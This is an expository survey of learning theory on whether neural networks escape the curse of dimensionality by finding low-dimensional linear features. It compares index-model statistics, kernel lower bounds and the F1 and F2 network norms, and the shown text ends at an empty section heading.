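# Whether neural networks learn low-dimensional linear features and so avoid the curse of dimensionality

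## What are the curse of dimensionality and a low-dimensional linear feature?

The curse of dimensionality is that the number of examples needed to learn a general function grows exponentially with the number of input variables. A small colour photograph has thousands of input variables, and a patient's record may have hundreds. According to classical statistics, learning an arbitrary smooth function of that many variables would take more data than people could collect, yet neural networks predict well from inputs of this size. One explanation is that the answer often depends on only a few weighted sums of the input variables, and that training finds those sums and then fits an easily learned function of them. Statisticians studied functions that depend on a few weighted sums, which have uses in econometrics and medicine, well before theorists used them to test what training does to a neural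 network.

### Learning as the estimation of a function

A learner predicts an answer y from x, a list of the values of d input variables. In regression, y is a number and the goal is to estimate f(x), the average answer over all cases with input x. The learner has n examples, each an input paired with a noisy answer.

Two-class classification can be reduced to regression. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses η(x) for the probability that the label is 1 given x. The best possible rule predicts 1 where η(x) exceeds 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, so a learner can estimate η by regression and threshold the estimate at 1/2. The resulting error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most twice the average absolute difference between the estimate and η.

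Without any assumption on f, the examples give no information about its values at the points between them. The usual assumption is that f is smooth, which roughly means that it has s derivatives of bounded size. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) gives an exact definition that also covers fractional s. If s = k + t, where k is a whole number and t is between 0 and 1, then every partial derivative of order k must exist, and its values at any two points must differ by at most a constant times the t-th power of the distance between them.

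Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found that the best achievable squared error for this class shrinks at the rate n^(-2s/(2s+d)). This is a minimax rate, meaning no method can guarantee a faster one for every function in the class.

The formula comes from balancing two sources of error. Suppose we estimate f at a point by fitting the examples within distance h of it. The estimate is off by about h^s because f bends within that distance, and it has noise of variance about 1/(n·h^d) because only about n·h^d examples are that close. Setting h^(2s) equal to 1/(n·h^d) gives h = n^(-1/(2s+d)), so the squared error is about n^(-2s/(2s+d)). The error falls slowly in high dimensions because h^d shrinks quickly as d grows, leaving few examples nearby. With 100 variables, a cube half as wide as the data in each variable holds about one part in 10^30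 of the volume, so it will almost never contain an example.

With constants dropped, a squared error of 0.1 requires n = 10^((2s+d)/(2s)) examples. For s = 2 this is 10^(1+d/4):

| Input variables d | Examples for squared error 0.1, s = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 18 |
| 10 | about 3,200 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 |
| 100 | about 10^26 |

Every four extra variables multiply the required sample size n by ten, so n has to grow exponentially with d. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that Stone's rate stops converging to zero once d is comparable to log n.

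For classifiers that threshold an estimate of η, the excess error rate falls like n^(-s/(2s+d)), and Audibert and Tsybakov cite a proof that in general no method improves on this. They also show that the rate is faster, sometimes faster than 1/n, when η(x) is seldom close to 1/2, because even a rough estimate then puts most inputs on the correct side of 1/2. But d stays in the denominator of the exponent, so for a fixed degree of smoothness the rate is still slow when d is large.

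Stone's rate is optimal, so no method, including neural networks, can beat it unless we assume more about f than smoothness. One old assumption is that f is a sum of d functions of one variable each, which improves the rate to the one-dimensional n^(-2s/(2s+1)). Index models use a different assumption.

### Linear features and index models

A linear feature is a weighted sum of the input variables, u·x = u₁x₁ + … + u_d x_d. Geometrically, it is the projection of the input onto the direction u. In a single-index model, the target depends on the input through only one linear feature, so f(x) = g(u·x), where g is a function of one variable called the link function. With two input variables, the graph of f looks like a sheet of corrugated iron, whose height changes across the ridges but not along them. With d variables, f is constant along the d − 1 directions perpendicular to u.

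A regression example is y = (u·x)² plus noise, which arises in phase retrieval, where an instrument records a signal's strength but not its sign. The simplest classification example is y = sign(u·x), which labels points +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other. If each label has a probability p of flipping, the average label given x is (1 − 2p)·sign(u·x), which is still a single-index model, with the link function scaled down.

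A multi-index model has r linear features, with r much smaller than d. If the r directions are the rows of a matrix U, the target is f(x) = g(Ux), where g takes r arguments. A committee machine is a classification example in which r linear classifiers each output +1 or −1 and the label is the majority vote.

The index space is the subspace that the hidden directions span. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, treat estimating this subspace as the central problem, rather than estimating the individual directions, because the target may not determine those directions uniquely. For example, the product of two features, z₁z₂, equals ((z₁+z₂)² − (z₁−z₂)²)/4, so the same target can be written in terms of z₁ and z₂ or in terms of their sum and difference. No amount of data can settle which pair is the "real" one, but data can determine the plane that both pairs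 span.

"Low-dimensional" here describes the target function. The inputs may vary equally in all d dimensions, and most of the theory assumes they do, with each variable drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Images may have another kind of structure, in which the inputs themselves lie near a curved surface of low dimension, and a small set of weighted sums may not capture that surface. Bruna and Hsu treat both kinds of structure as cases of a more general form, f(x) = g(Φ(x)), where the feature map Φ can be any function simpler than f. Linear features are the case in which Φ is a matrix.

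### The price of not knowing the direction

If the learner knows u, it can replace each input x with the single number u·x and fit a curve through the pairs (u·x, y). The problem then has dimension 1, and for s = 2 the number of examples required drops from about 10^26 at d = 100 to about 18. With r known directions the dimension is r, and the same formula gives about 56 examples for r = 3.

*Conditional regression for single-index models* (2020) raises the remaining question of how much harder estimation is when the direction is unknown. Stone had conjectured that the rate would be no worse. Gaïffas and Lecué proved this in *Optimal rates and adaptation in the single-index model using aggregation* (2007), with matching upper and lower bounds of order n^(-2s/(2s+1)). Their method lays a fine grid of candidate directions over half the unit sphere and fits a one-dimensional curve for each candidate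 on part of the data. It then averages the fits, with weights that fall off exponentially in the squared error on the held-out examples. In their simulations with 400 examples, the average squared error for one of the test curves was 0.005 for d = 2 and 0.006 for d = 3 and d = 4.

That result holds d fixed as n grows, so its rate doesn't show how the error depends on d. In the proof, choosing among the candidate directions adds an error of about d/n, up to logarithms. This is negligible next to n^(-2s/(2s+1)) when d = 4, but it is by far the largest part of the error when d = 1,000 and n = 500.

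A direction in d dimensions consists of d − 1 free numbers, and any method needs a number of examples at least proportional to d to estimate it to a fixed accuracy. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, assuming that a small turn of the direction changes the distribution of the answers only slightly (as it does with Gaussian noise and a smooth link). They show that for any method, there is some direction for which the expected squared distance between estimate and truth is at least a constant times d/n. The number of clearly distinct directions grows exponentially with d, so identifying the right one takes an amount of information proportional to d, and each example supplies only a bounded amount.

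At least about d examples are therefore needed, and with unlimited computing time an estimator can succeed with about that many. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) shows that about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for an estimate û with (û·u)² at least 1 − ε². Bruna and Hsu give dr/ε² for an index space of dimension r. Noise increases the number needed. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), the number of examples per input variable needed to get any information about the direction grows in inverse proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio. Fewer examples can be enough if it is known that only k of the d weights matter and the link has a non-zero average slope. About k·log(2d/k) can then suffice, which is roughly 30 for k = 5 and d = 1,000.

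Much of the theory aims only for weak recovery of the hidden direction u, not an accurate estimate. The overlap between two unit vectors û and u is |û·u|, which is 1 when they lie on the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. A direction picked at random overlaps with u by only about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. Weak recovery means finding an estimate whose overlap stays above some fixed constant, say 0.1, however large d becomes. Getting from 1/√d to that constant is often the step that needs the most examples. Joshi and colleagues first prove weak recovery and then refine the estimate until it is accurate, still with a number of examples proportional to d. For an index space, the estimated subspace must overlap in this way with every hidden direction, since an estimate could otherwise capture two directions out of three and miss the last.

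### Two meanings of "avoiding the curse"

The stronger form of the claim that a method avoids the curse of dimensionality is that it avoids the exponential growth in d of the number of samples needed to learn general smooth functions, which follows from Stone's rate. No method avoids this growth for all such functions, so the claim can only mean that the target has some structure, such as dependence on only a few directions in the input (a small index space), and that the method exploits it.

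The weaker claim is about polynomials, and its baseline is methods with fixed features. Such a method uses a list of functions of x that doesn't depend on the training labels, and learns only the weight on each function. Kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, are an example. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) note in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* that the polynomials of degree q in d variables span a space of about d^q dimensions, so learning an arbitrary one takes about d^q examples by any method. With d = 100 and q = 4, there are about 4.6 million coefficients. But a polynomial of the form g(u·x) is determined by the five coefficients of g and the direction u, a little over a hundred numbers in all.

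Methods with fixed features do not benefit when the target depends on only a few directions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) that, given between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, kernels that treat all directions alike can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. These kernels need about d^q examples to fit a polynomial of degree q even if it depends on a single hidden direction, because their features don't favour that direction over any other.

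A theorem that a network learns g(u·x) from about d examples when kernels need d^q is a much weaker result than one showing that networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. For a fixed degree q, d^q grows polynomially in d, not exponentially. The theorem also applies to polynomials with hidden structure, so it doesn't change Stone's bound for general smooth functions.

### Networks, training and feature learning

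The simplest network on which these questions make sense has two layers. It computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m),

where m is the number of neurons and σ is a fixed bent function, often σ(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron takes one linear feature w_j·x, shifts it by b_j and bends it. The output layer then adds the results with weights a_j. The vectors w_j make up the first layer, and they are the only place where the network can store a direction.

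Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, commonly the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the target outputs. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small step downhill. If the w_j and b_j are fixed, finding the best a_j is ordinary linear regression. Training the w_j too is harder, because the loss then has flat regions and possibly dips where gradient descent can stall.

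Feature learning is a change in the network's internal representation during training that adapts it to the task. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adaptation to the low-dimensional structure of the task. In a two-layer network with an index-model target, this means that the vectors w_j, which initially point in all directions, turn towards the index space.

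The weights need not turn during training. With very wide networks, large initial weights or small learning rates, they can fit the data while barely moving from where they began. The network's output then changes almost linearly in the weights, and its derivatives with respect to the weights at the starting point act as a fixed set of features. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) derives the corresponding kernel for two-layer networks, which is a sum of one term per layer and converges to a fixed limit as m grows. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) uses this kernel to tell the two regimes apart, since it changes during training when the network learns features and stays fixed when training is lazy. A network in the kernel regime is in effect a fixed-feature method, so the d^q scaling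 applies to it too.

Whether a network avoids the curse on an index model depends on three questions, which have different answers. The first, about representation, is whether any weights bring the network close to f. Such weights exist for a single-index target, because if every w_j points along u and the shifts b_j vary, the bent lines can add up to as close a copy of the curve g as one likes. The second, about statistics, is whether the examples determine the function. About d examples are enough to determine the direction u, as above.

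Neither answer settles whether gradient descent finds such weights. The estimators that need only the minimum of d examples work by checking a list of candidate directions that grows exponentially with d, so their computing time grows exponentially too. For one modest grid, Gaïffas and Lecué count 1,079 curve fits at d = 2 and 72,722 at d = 3, which is why they go on to search only near the most promising directions. Bruna and Hsu describe a conjecture that, for some problems, there is a whole range of sample sizes where the data determine the direction but no algorithm can find it in reasonable time. If the conjecture holds, gradient descent must also fail in that range, because it is a fast algorithm.

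## What can methods other than neural networks do with a hidden direction?

Statisticians have much faster ways to find a hidden direction than checking every candidate. Their methods assume that the target is an index model. According to *Structural adaptation via $L_p$-norm oracle inequalities* (2007), Stone argued in 1985 that the best achievable rate for a structured model should depend on the effective dimension of the target, not the number of input variables. The statistical methods show how nearly that rate can be reached when computing time is limited. Methods with fixed features, such as kernels, assume nothing about directions, and they show how much worse a method does when it ignores them.

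### Averages that point along the hidden direction

The simplest method multiplies each input by its answer and averages the products, v̂ = (1/n)·(y₁x₁ + … + y_nx_n). If the d input variables are independent standard Gaussians and y = g(u·x) plus noise, with u of length 1, then z = u·x is also a standard Gaussian. Each input is the sum of zu and a remainder perpendicular to u. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the remainder is independent of z and averages to zero, so E[yx] = E[g(z)z]·u.

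Stein's lemma turns this into a condition on the link function. For a standard Gaussian z, the lemma gives E[z·g(z)] = E[g′(z)]. The proof is integration by parts: the Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(z) = −zφ(z), so the integral of z·g·φ equals minus the integral of g·φ′, which equals the integral of g′·φ. Therefore

E[yx] = E[g′(z)]·u.

The average of yx points along u whenever the link g has a non-zero average slope, and the learner doesn't need to know g. Bruna and Hsu also work out that any number of examples n well above d is enough. Each term yx has a squared length of about d, so the average of n terms contains noise of squared length about d/n, while the signal has a fixed length.

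This estimator works well for classification with labels y = sign(u·x), where E[yx] = E|z|·u, or about 0.80u. With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the signal has squared length 0.64 and the noise 0.1, so v̂ overlaps with u by about 0.93. If one label in ten is wrong, the signal's length shrinks by a fifth and the overlap is still about 0.90.

The method fails completely for y = z², however much data it has. The slope 2z averages to zero because x and −x are equally likely and have the same y, so their contributions cancel.

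Principal Hessian directions, a method that Li proposed in 1992, gets around this by averaging a matrix, y(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix. For a unit vector v perpendicular to u, the average of y((v·x)² − 1) is zero, since v·x is independent of y and has variance 1. Along u the average is E[g(z)(z² − 1)], and applying Stein's lemma twice turns this into E[g″(z)]. So

E[y(xxᵀ − I)] = E[g″(z)]·uuᵀ.

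The only direction with a non-zero eigenvalue is u. For g(z) = z² that eigenvalue is 2, and about d examples are again enough to find u.

The same matrix works for several directions at once, since its expectation is then UᵀE[∇²g]U, where ∇²g is the matrix of second derivatives of g. For the product z₁z₂, the non-zero eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and their eigenvectors lie along z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the other pair of features that describes this target. Bruna and Hsu also describe a use in classification, where the label is 1 inside a symmetric convex region of the index space and 0 outside it. Among inputs labelled 1, the variance is below 1 in every hidden direction, because the region cuts off the tails, and exactly 1 in all other directions. The hidden directions are therefore those with negative eigenvalues.

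Both averages are zero for g(z) = z³ − 3z. Its slope, 3z² − 3, averages to 3 − 3 = 0, and its second derivative, 6z, also averages to 0. Third-order averages would detect this link because its third derivative is 6, but they form an array of d³ numbers, which is much harder to estimate.

### Sorting the examples by their answers

*Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* (Li, 1991) regresses x on y instead of y on x. The usual regression function E[y|x] depends on d variables, whereas E[x|y] consists of d functions of the single variable y, each easy to estimate even when d is large.

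Sliced inverse regression rescales the inputs to have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlations. It sorts the examples by y, cuts them into slices, and averages the inputs in each slice. It then finds the few directions along which these averages vary most, and undoes the rescaling. With Gaussian inputs, the part of the rescaled x perpendicular to the index space is independent of y. That part averages to zero in every slice, so apart from sampling error, all the slice averages lie in the index space.

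Sorting the examples by y can reveal u where the two moment methods fail. The link z³ − 3z has a local maximum of 2 at z = −1, so without noise y exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2. About 2.3% of examples satisfy this, and their average input is about 2.4u. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, about 230 examples have y above 2, and the average of their inputs has an overlap of about 0.96 with u.

In one of Li's simulations, the method reduced 10 input variables to 2 using 400 observations. Duan and Li (1991) proved in *Slicing Regression* that, for a single hidden direction, the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Most of their results require inputs with an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, but they also bound the bias for other distributions and find it small when the symmetry nearly holds. Li's theorem needs a slightly weaker condition, that the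 average of any other weighted sum of the inputs, given the hidden features, is a linear function of those features.

Slice averages still fail for y = z², because z is equally likely to be √y or −√y. Li pointed out that the covariance of the inputs within a slice can reveal the direction. Given y, the variance of z is y, while the variance along every perpendicular direction stays 1. According to Bruna and Hsu, fast algorithms recover u from about d examples whenever the mean of z or of z² changes with y. They also say that the same idea underlies an algorithm by Chen and Meka, which learns noise-free polynomials of a few hidden features from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

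Dalalyan, Juditsky and Spokoiny, in *A new algorithm for estimating the effective dimension-reduction subspace*, list two weaknesses of this family of methods, in which they include principal Hessian directions. The methods need the linearity condition on the inputs, and they are not guaranteed to find the whole index space.

### Fitting curves and following gradients

Projection pursuit regression does not require Gaussian inputs. *Projection Pursuit Regression* (Friedman and Stuetzle, 1980) models the target as g₁(w₁·x) + g₂(w₂·x) + …, a sum of smooth curves. The procedure looks for the direction and curve that together best fit the target, subtracts that fit, and repeats on what remains. A two-layer network has almost the same form, but its neurons all share one nonlinear function σ and training adjusts them together, whereas projection pursuit fits a new curve for each direction.

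Finding w₁ is the hard part. With Gaussian inputs and the link z³ − 3z, the best curve along a direction whose overlap with u is m explains a fraction m⁶ of the variance of the answers. A random direction in 100 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.1, so the curve explains about one millionth of the variance, which gives a search starting there almost no information about which way to move. Li describes a related method that searches globally for the best projection onto several directions, and considers it very computer-intensive because the search is hard and each candidate requires smoothing in several dimensions.

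Gradients offer a way to avoid the search. If f(x) = g(Ux), the chain rule gives ∇f(x) = Uᵀ∇g(Ux), so the gradient lies in the index space at every point x. Averaging the gradients isn't enough, because for one direction the average is E[g′(z)]·u, the same quantity as before, which is zero for z². The outer product ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, a d-by-d matrix, doesn't change when the gradient changes sign. Its average for a single-index model is E[g′(z)²]·uuᵀ, where E[g′(z)²] is 4 for z² and 18 for z³ − 3z, and is zero only when g is constant. Bruna and Hsu explain that under mild conditions the columns of the average outer product span the whole index space, whatever the distribution of the inputs. When this average is computed from a fitted predictor instead of the unknown f, it is called the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.

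But gradients aren't observed, so they have to be estimated. The standard estimate at a point x fits a linear function to the examples within distance h of x, which takes at least d + 1 examples. For inputs spread over the cube [−1, 1]^d, h must therefore be at least about n^(−1/d), up to a constant. With d = 50 and n = 800, n^(−1/d) is 0.87, so the fit isn't local and the curse of dimensionality returns.

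### Refining a rough first estimate

Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues (2001), in *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction*, start from this poor estimate and improve it. They argue that even a rough set of gradients contains some information about the index space. If we knew the index space exactly, we could fit each plane to all the examples in a cylinder that is narrow along the hidden directions and unlimited in all directions perpendicular to them. Distant examples would do no harm, because f doesn't change in those perpendicular directions. The cylinder could be very narrow and still contain plenty of examples.

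The procedure approaches this ideal in rounds:

1. Estimate the gradient at every example, using spherical windows.
2. Average the gradients with several different weights, such as 1, x_j and x_jx_k. For z² the unweighted average vanishes, but the averages weighted by x_j do not.
3. Squeeze the windows along the directions of these averages, stretch them in all perpendicular directions, and estimate the gradients again.
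4. Repeat, squeezing and stretching a little more each time. For n = 800 this takes about 13 rounds.

In the last round, the windows are about n^(−1/3) wide along each hidden direction and cover most of the data in the other directions. Such a window holds about n·n^(−r/3) examples, so with more than three hidden directions it would be nearly empty for large n. For r ≤ 3, Hristache and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated index space falls like n^(−1/2), whereas the error of the first-round estimate falls only like n^(−1/d) when d > 4. Dalalyan and colleagues later changed how the method combines the averages and reached the same n^(−1/2) rate for r ≤ 4, up to a logarithmic factor.

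In their simulations, Hristache and colleagues used the two-feature link (z₁³ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂³) with uniformly distributed inputs. Changing the sign of both features leaves the output unchanged, so the version of sliced inverse regression that uses slice averages failed. They compared their method with a second version, SIR II, and with principal Hessian directions. The table gives the mean loss for 800 examples. A loss of 0 means the estimated space contains the index space, and a loss of 1 means it misses the index space entirely.

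| Input variables d | First round | Final round | SIR II | Principal Hessian directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 0.166 | 0.023 | 0.157 | 0.180 |
| 50 | 0.617 | 0.062 | 0.265 | 0.324 |

At d = 50 the first estimate is much worse than the competing methods, but refinement still cuts its loss by a factor of ten. Hristache and colleagues tuned the competing methods for each problem and ran their own with default settings, which favoured the competing methods. However, the uniform inputs put those methods at a disadvantage because they may violate the assumptions behind them.

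The theorem replaces d with r only in the exponent of n. The constants in front still depend on d, and the proof keeps d fixed while n grows, so it doesn't establish how many examples the method needs when d is in the thousands. The method also needs some signal in the first round for the later rounds to amplify. For the moment methods, a number of examples proportional to d is enough, but only for Gaussian or similar inputs and for links whose relevant average doesn't vanish.

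### What fixed features cost

Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f̂(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_nK(x, x_n). The weights minimise the squared training error plus a penalty that keeps f̂ from varying too sharply. Random-features regression fits only the output layer of a two-layer network and leaves the first layer at its random initial weights. Ghorbani and colleagues treat this method together with networks in the kernel regime, because both become kernel methods as the number of neurons goes to infinity.

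If the initial weights have no preferred direction, the resulting kernel has none either. For inputs on a sphere, K(x, x′) then depends only on the angle between x and x′. This is true of fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian initial weights, so adding layers in the kernel regime doesn't give the kernel a preferred direction.

A short counting argument shows why such a kernel needs about d^q examples. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere and the target is a function of u·x that is purely of degree q, meaning that it is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. In high dimensions the target is close to z³ − 3z for q = 3 and to z⁴ − 6z² + 3 for q = 4. The purely degree-q functions on the sphere form a space of dimension B, where B is about d^q/q! for large d.

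With n examples, the predictor is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, so its degree-q part lies in a subspace of at most n dimensions. As u ranges over all directions, the corresponding targets spread evenly over the B dimensions, so on average the subspace contains at most a fraction n/B of the target's squared length. Rotating the inputs and the target together changes neither the kernel nor the distribution of the inputs, so the bound n/B holds for the expected fraction whichever direction is the true one. It holds even if someone picks the weights a_i with full knowledge of the target.

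For d = 100 and q = 4, d^q is 10^8, but the exact dimension B is about 4.4 million, because d^q leaves out the factor 1/q! = 1/24. A rotation-invariant kernel can therefore explain at most about 0.2% of the variance of a purely degree-4 target with 10,000 examples, and at most about 23% with a million.

Sorting examples by their answers works far better on the same problem. If y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3 without noise, then y exceeds 3 exactly when z² exceeds 6, which happens for 1.4% of examples, or about 143 out of 10,000. Among those, z has a variance of about 7.8, against 1 in every perpendicular direction. Sampling error can raise the apparent variance in the perpendicular directions to about 3.4, but that is still well below 7.8, so the direction of largest variance lies close to u. The learner then only has to fit a curve in one variable. Finding the direction first reduces the number of examples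 needed from millions to thousands.

Ghorbani and colleagues separated the effect of the directions from the effect of the fitting method in an experiment. Their target was the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all d input variables, with d = 30 and d = 50. A linearised network did no better than predicting a constant. They then placed the neurons by hand along the coordinate axes, because each term of the target depends on a single coordinate, and fitted only the output weights by least squares. The error fell well below that of the constant prediction.

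They also compare kernels with gradient descent on the simplest possible target, a single neuron σ(u·x). Earlier work had shown that gradient descent learns this target from about d·log d examples, under technical conditions on σ. With fewer than d^(ℓ+1) examples, a kernel's error stays above a fixed level because the kernel can't learn the part of σ above degree ℓ. But that level can be low. For σ(z) = max(0, z), the part above degree 2 has only about 3% of the variance, so a kernel with somewhat more than d² examples could be a fair predictor. The gap between kernels and methods that find u is large only if much of the target's variance is in high degrees, or if the task requires high accuracy. Gradient descent also had a large advantage in this comparison because it trained one neuron with the correct σ, which amounts to assuming a single-index model with a known link.

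*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves a lower bound on the size of the model instead of the number of examples. The target is also one neuron, max(0, w·x + b), with Gaussian inputs. The result covers any weighted sum of random features, including features that are themselves deep networks, provided that the features aren't exponentially large. For some w of norm d² and some b, any such sum with squared error below 1/50 needs either a number of features exponential in d or a weight exponentially large in d. If the features depend on the input only through its product with a random matrix, as in an ordinary network, this is true for every direction of w.

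This exponential is much worse than d^q, but the two results concern different targets. A neuron with weights of length d² can produce outputs of order d², so an error of 1/50 is very strict relative to the size of the outputs. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that gradient descent on a wide network that stays near its initial weights learns polynomials of bounded degree, with a network size exponential in the degree. The results are consistent because no low-degree polynomial comes close to a neuron with such large weights.

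All these lower bounds assume inputs that spread evenly in every direction, and kernels do better when the inputs have a few strong directions that line up with the target. The bounds also assume features that point in all directions. Ghorbani and colleagues remark that drawing the random features from within the index space would help significantly. So fixed-feature methods lack only the directions. Methods other than neural networks can find those directions, often from about d examples, but only because a statistician assumed that they exist and chose a method to suit the inputs and the link. Ordinary network training includes no such step. If gradient descent still turns the neurons towards the index space, the network differs from these methods because it finds the directions without anyone having specified that there are any.

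## Can a neural network in principle avoid the curse?

If the target is an index model and computing time is unlimited, a two-layer network can avoid the curse. When the total size of its output weights is limited, the best-fitting network learns a function of r hidden directions from a number of examples that grows as a power of d, without the directions being specified beforehand. The measure of size matters, because a slightly different one turns the network into a kernel method.

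### How many neurons are enough

Barron proved in 1993 that, for a certain class of functions, the number of neurons a network needs for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of inputs. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) builds on results of this kind.

A sampling argument shows why they hold. Suppose f is a sum of neurons a_jσ(w_j·x + b_j), possibly infinitely many, where each σ(w_j·x + b_j) is at most 1 in size and the absolute values |a_j| add up to A. We can build a smaller network by drawing t neurons at random, choosing neuron j with probability |a_j|/A, and giving each drawn neuron an output weight of A/t with the sign of a_j. The expected output of this network is f(x). Each draw contributes a variance of at most (A/t)², so the expected squared error is at most A²/t. At least one such network must do as well as the average, so some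 network with t neurons has squared error at most A²/t. For A = 10 and a squared error of 0.1, a thousand neurons are enough for any input dimension d.

However, A can grow with d or be infinite. For σ(z) = max(0, z), Bach shows that A is finite if f has about (d+3)/2 bounded derivatives, or 52 for d = 100. Few functions of practical interest are known to be that smooth. If we know only that the slope of f is bounded, the number of neurons in Bach's construction still grows exponentially with d.

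Index models don't have this problem. Suppose f(x) = g(u·x) and every neuron points along u. The neuron that bends at t then has weight g″(t), so apart from a straight-line part, A is the integral of |g″| over the range of u·x. Two bounded derivatives of g are enough for any d, and d affects A only if it changes g or that range.

### Two ways to measure the size of a network

Bach calls the set of functions with finite A the space F1. The F1 norm of f is the smallest sum of the |a_j| over all ways of writing f as a sum of neurons, with every (w_j, b_j) scaled to the same length.

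Both norms are defined by writing f(x) as the average of p(v)σ(v·x) over neurons v spread evenly over all directions, where p(v) is the weight on neuron v. The F2 norm is the smallest possible square root of the average of p(v)², and the F1 norm is the smallest possible average of |p(v)|, over all choices of p that give f.

The choice between |p| and p² determines whether a network can concentrate on a few directions. Suppose there are N possible neurons and f is exactly one of them. Then p is N on that neuron and 0 on the others. The average of |p| is 1, while the average of p² is N, so the measure based on squares gives √N. As N goes to infinity, √N grows without limit while the average of |p| stays at 1. Bach notes that a single neuron has an F1 norm of at most 1, but in general no finite F2 norm. A limit on the F2 norm therefore forces the network to spread its weight over many directions,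 whereas concentrating the weight does not increase the F1 norm.

The F1 norm of g(u·x) doesn't depend on d, but g may still need about d/2 derivatives for g(u·x) to have a finite F2 norm. Even for the linear function u·x, the F2 norm grows like √d, while the F1 norm is at most 2 because u·x = σ(u·x) − σ(−u·x).

Limiting the F2 norm amounts to random-features regression with a penalty on the squared output weights, while limiting the F1 norm amounts to training both layers with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of all squared weights. With σ(z) = max(0, z), multiplying w_j and b_j by a positive constant and dividing a_j by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The scaling that minimises a_j² + |w_j|² makes the two terms equal, so their sum is 2|a_j||w_j|. Weight decay therefore penalises the sum of |a_j||w_j|, which is the F1 norm except for how the shifts b_j count.

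### How many examples the best fit needs

Bach studies the network with the smallest average training loss among all those with an F1 norm of at most δ. Suppose the target has bounded slope and depends on r linear features. Increasing δ raises the error from having finitely many examples, which scales as δ/√n and depends on d only through the length of the inputs. It also lowers the error from not being able to represent the target exactly, which scales as δ^(-2/(r+1)). The two errors balance when δ = n^((r+1)/(2(r+3))), which makes both about n^(-1/(r+3)).

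The table gives Bach's bounds on the excess loss (the expected loss beyond that of the best predictor), omitting constants and logarithms. The factor √d appears because an input with d variables of bounded size can have a length of up to √d.

| Target | Bound on the excess loss |
|---|---|
| Any function with bounded slope | n^(-1/(d+3)) |
| A function of r linear features | √d · n^(-1/(r+3)) |
| A sum of k curves, each in one linear feature | k√d · n^(-1/4) |
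| A network of k neurons | k√d · n^(-1/2) |
| A linear function | √d · n^(-1/2) |

For an excess loss of ε, the second row requires about (√d/ε)^(r+3) examples. With d = 100, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^8, against 10^103 for the first row. These are upper bounds without their constants, so they show how the number of examples grows but do not predict real sample sizes. The number grows polynomially with d for a fixed r but exponentially with r, so a target with dozens of hidden directions would still require impractically many examples.

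Every row uses the same network and the same kind of penalty, and only δ has to be chosen to suit the target. With the F2 norm, Bach's rate is n^(-1/(d+3)) in every row except the one for linear functions, where it is better. This is consistent with the lower bounds that Ghorbani and colleagues proved for kernels. If only a few input variables matter, penalising the absolute values of the input weights replaces the factor √d with a power of log d, so d can be much larger than n.

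A low error doesn't prove that the network's first layer contains the hidden directions. In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) study a network that first multiplies the input by a matrix with r rows and then applies ordinary layers. They prove that if the network has the smallest possible squared training error, the span of those rows converges to the index space as n grows. The proof assumes that r is known and that missing any part of the index space would noticeably worsen the fit, but it doesn't need Gaussian inputs.

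One simulation used 1,000 examples with six inputs and a discontinuous target that depends on three directions. The average distance between the network's estimate of the space spanned by those directions and the true space was 0.075, compared with 0.55 for the best of five classical methods. The network did worse with 200 examples of a noisy target that depends on two directions, where its distance was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for a method that compares the covariances of the inputs within slices.

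They also predicted the next day's temperatures in Seoul from 21 variables, choosing r by cross-validation. The network with the extra matrix had a test error of 0.60, against 0.77 for a plain network. But cross-validation chose an average r of 19.6, so a small number of hidden directions can't explain the improvement.

### Extra linear layers favour fewer directions

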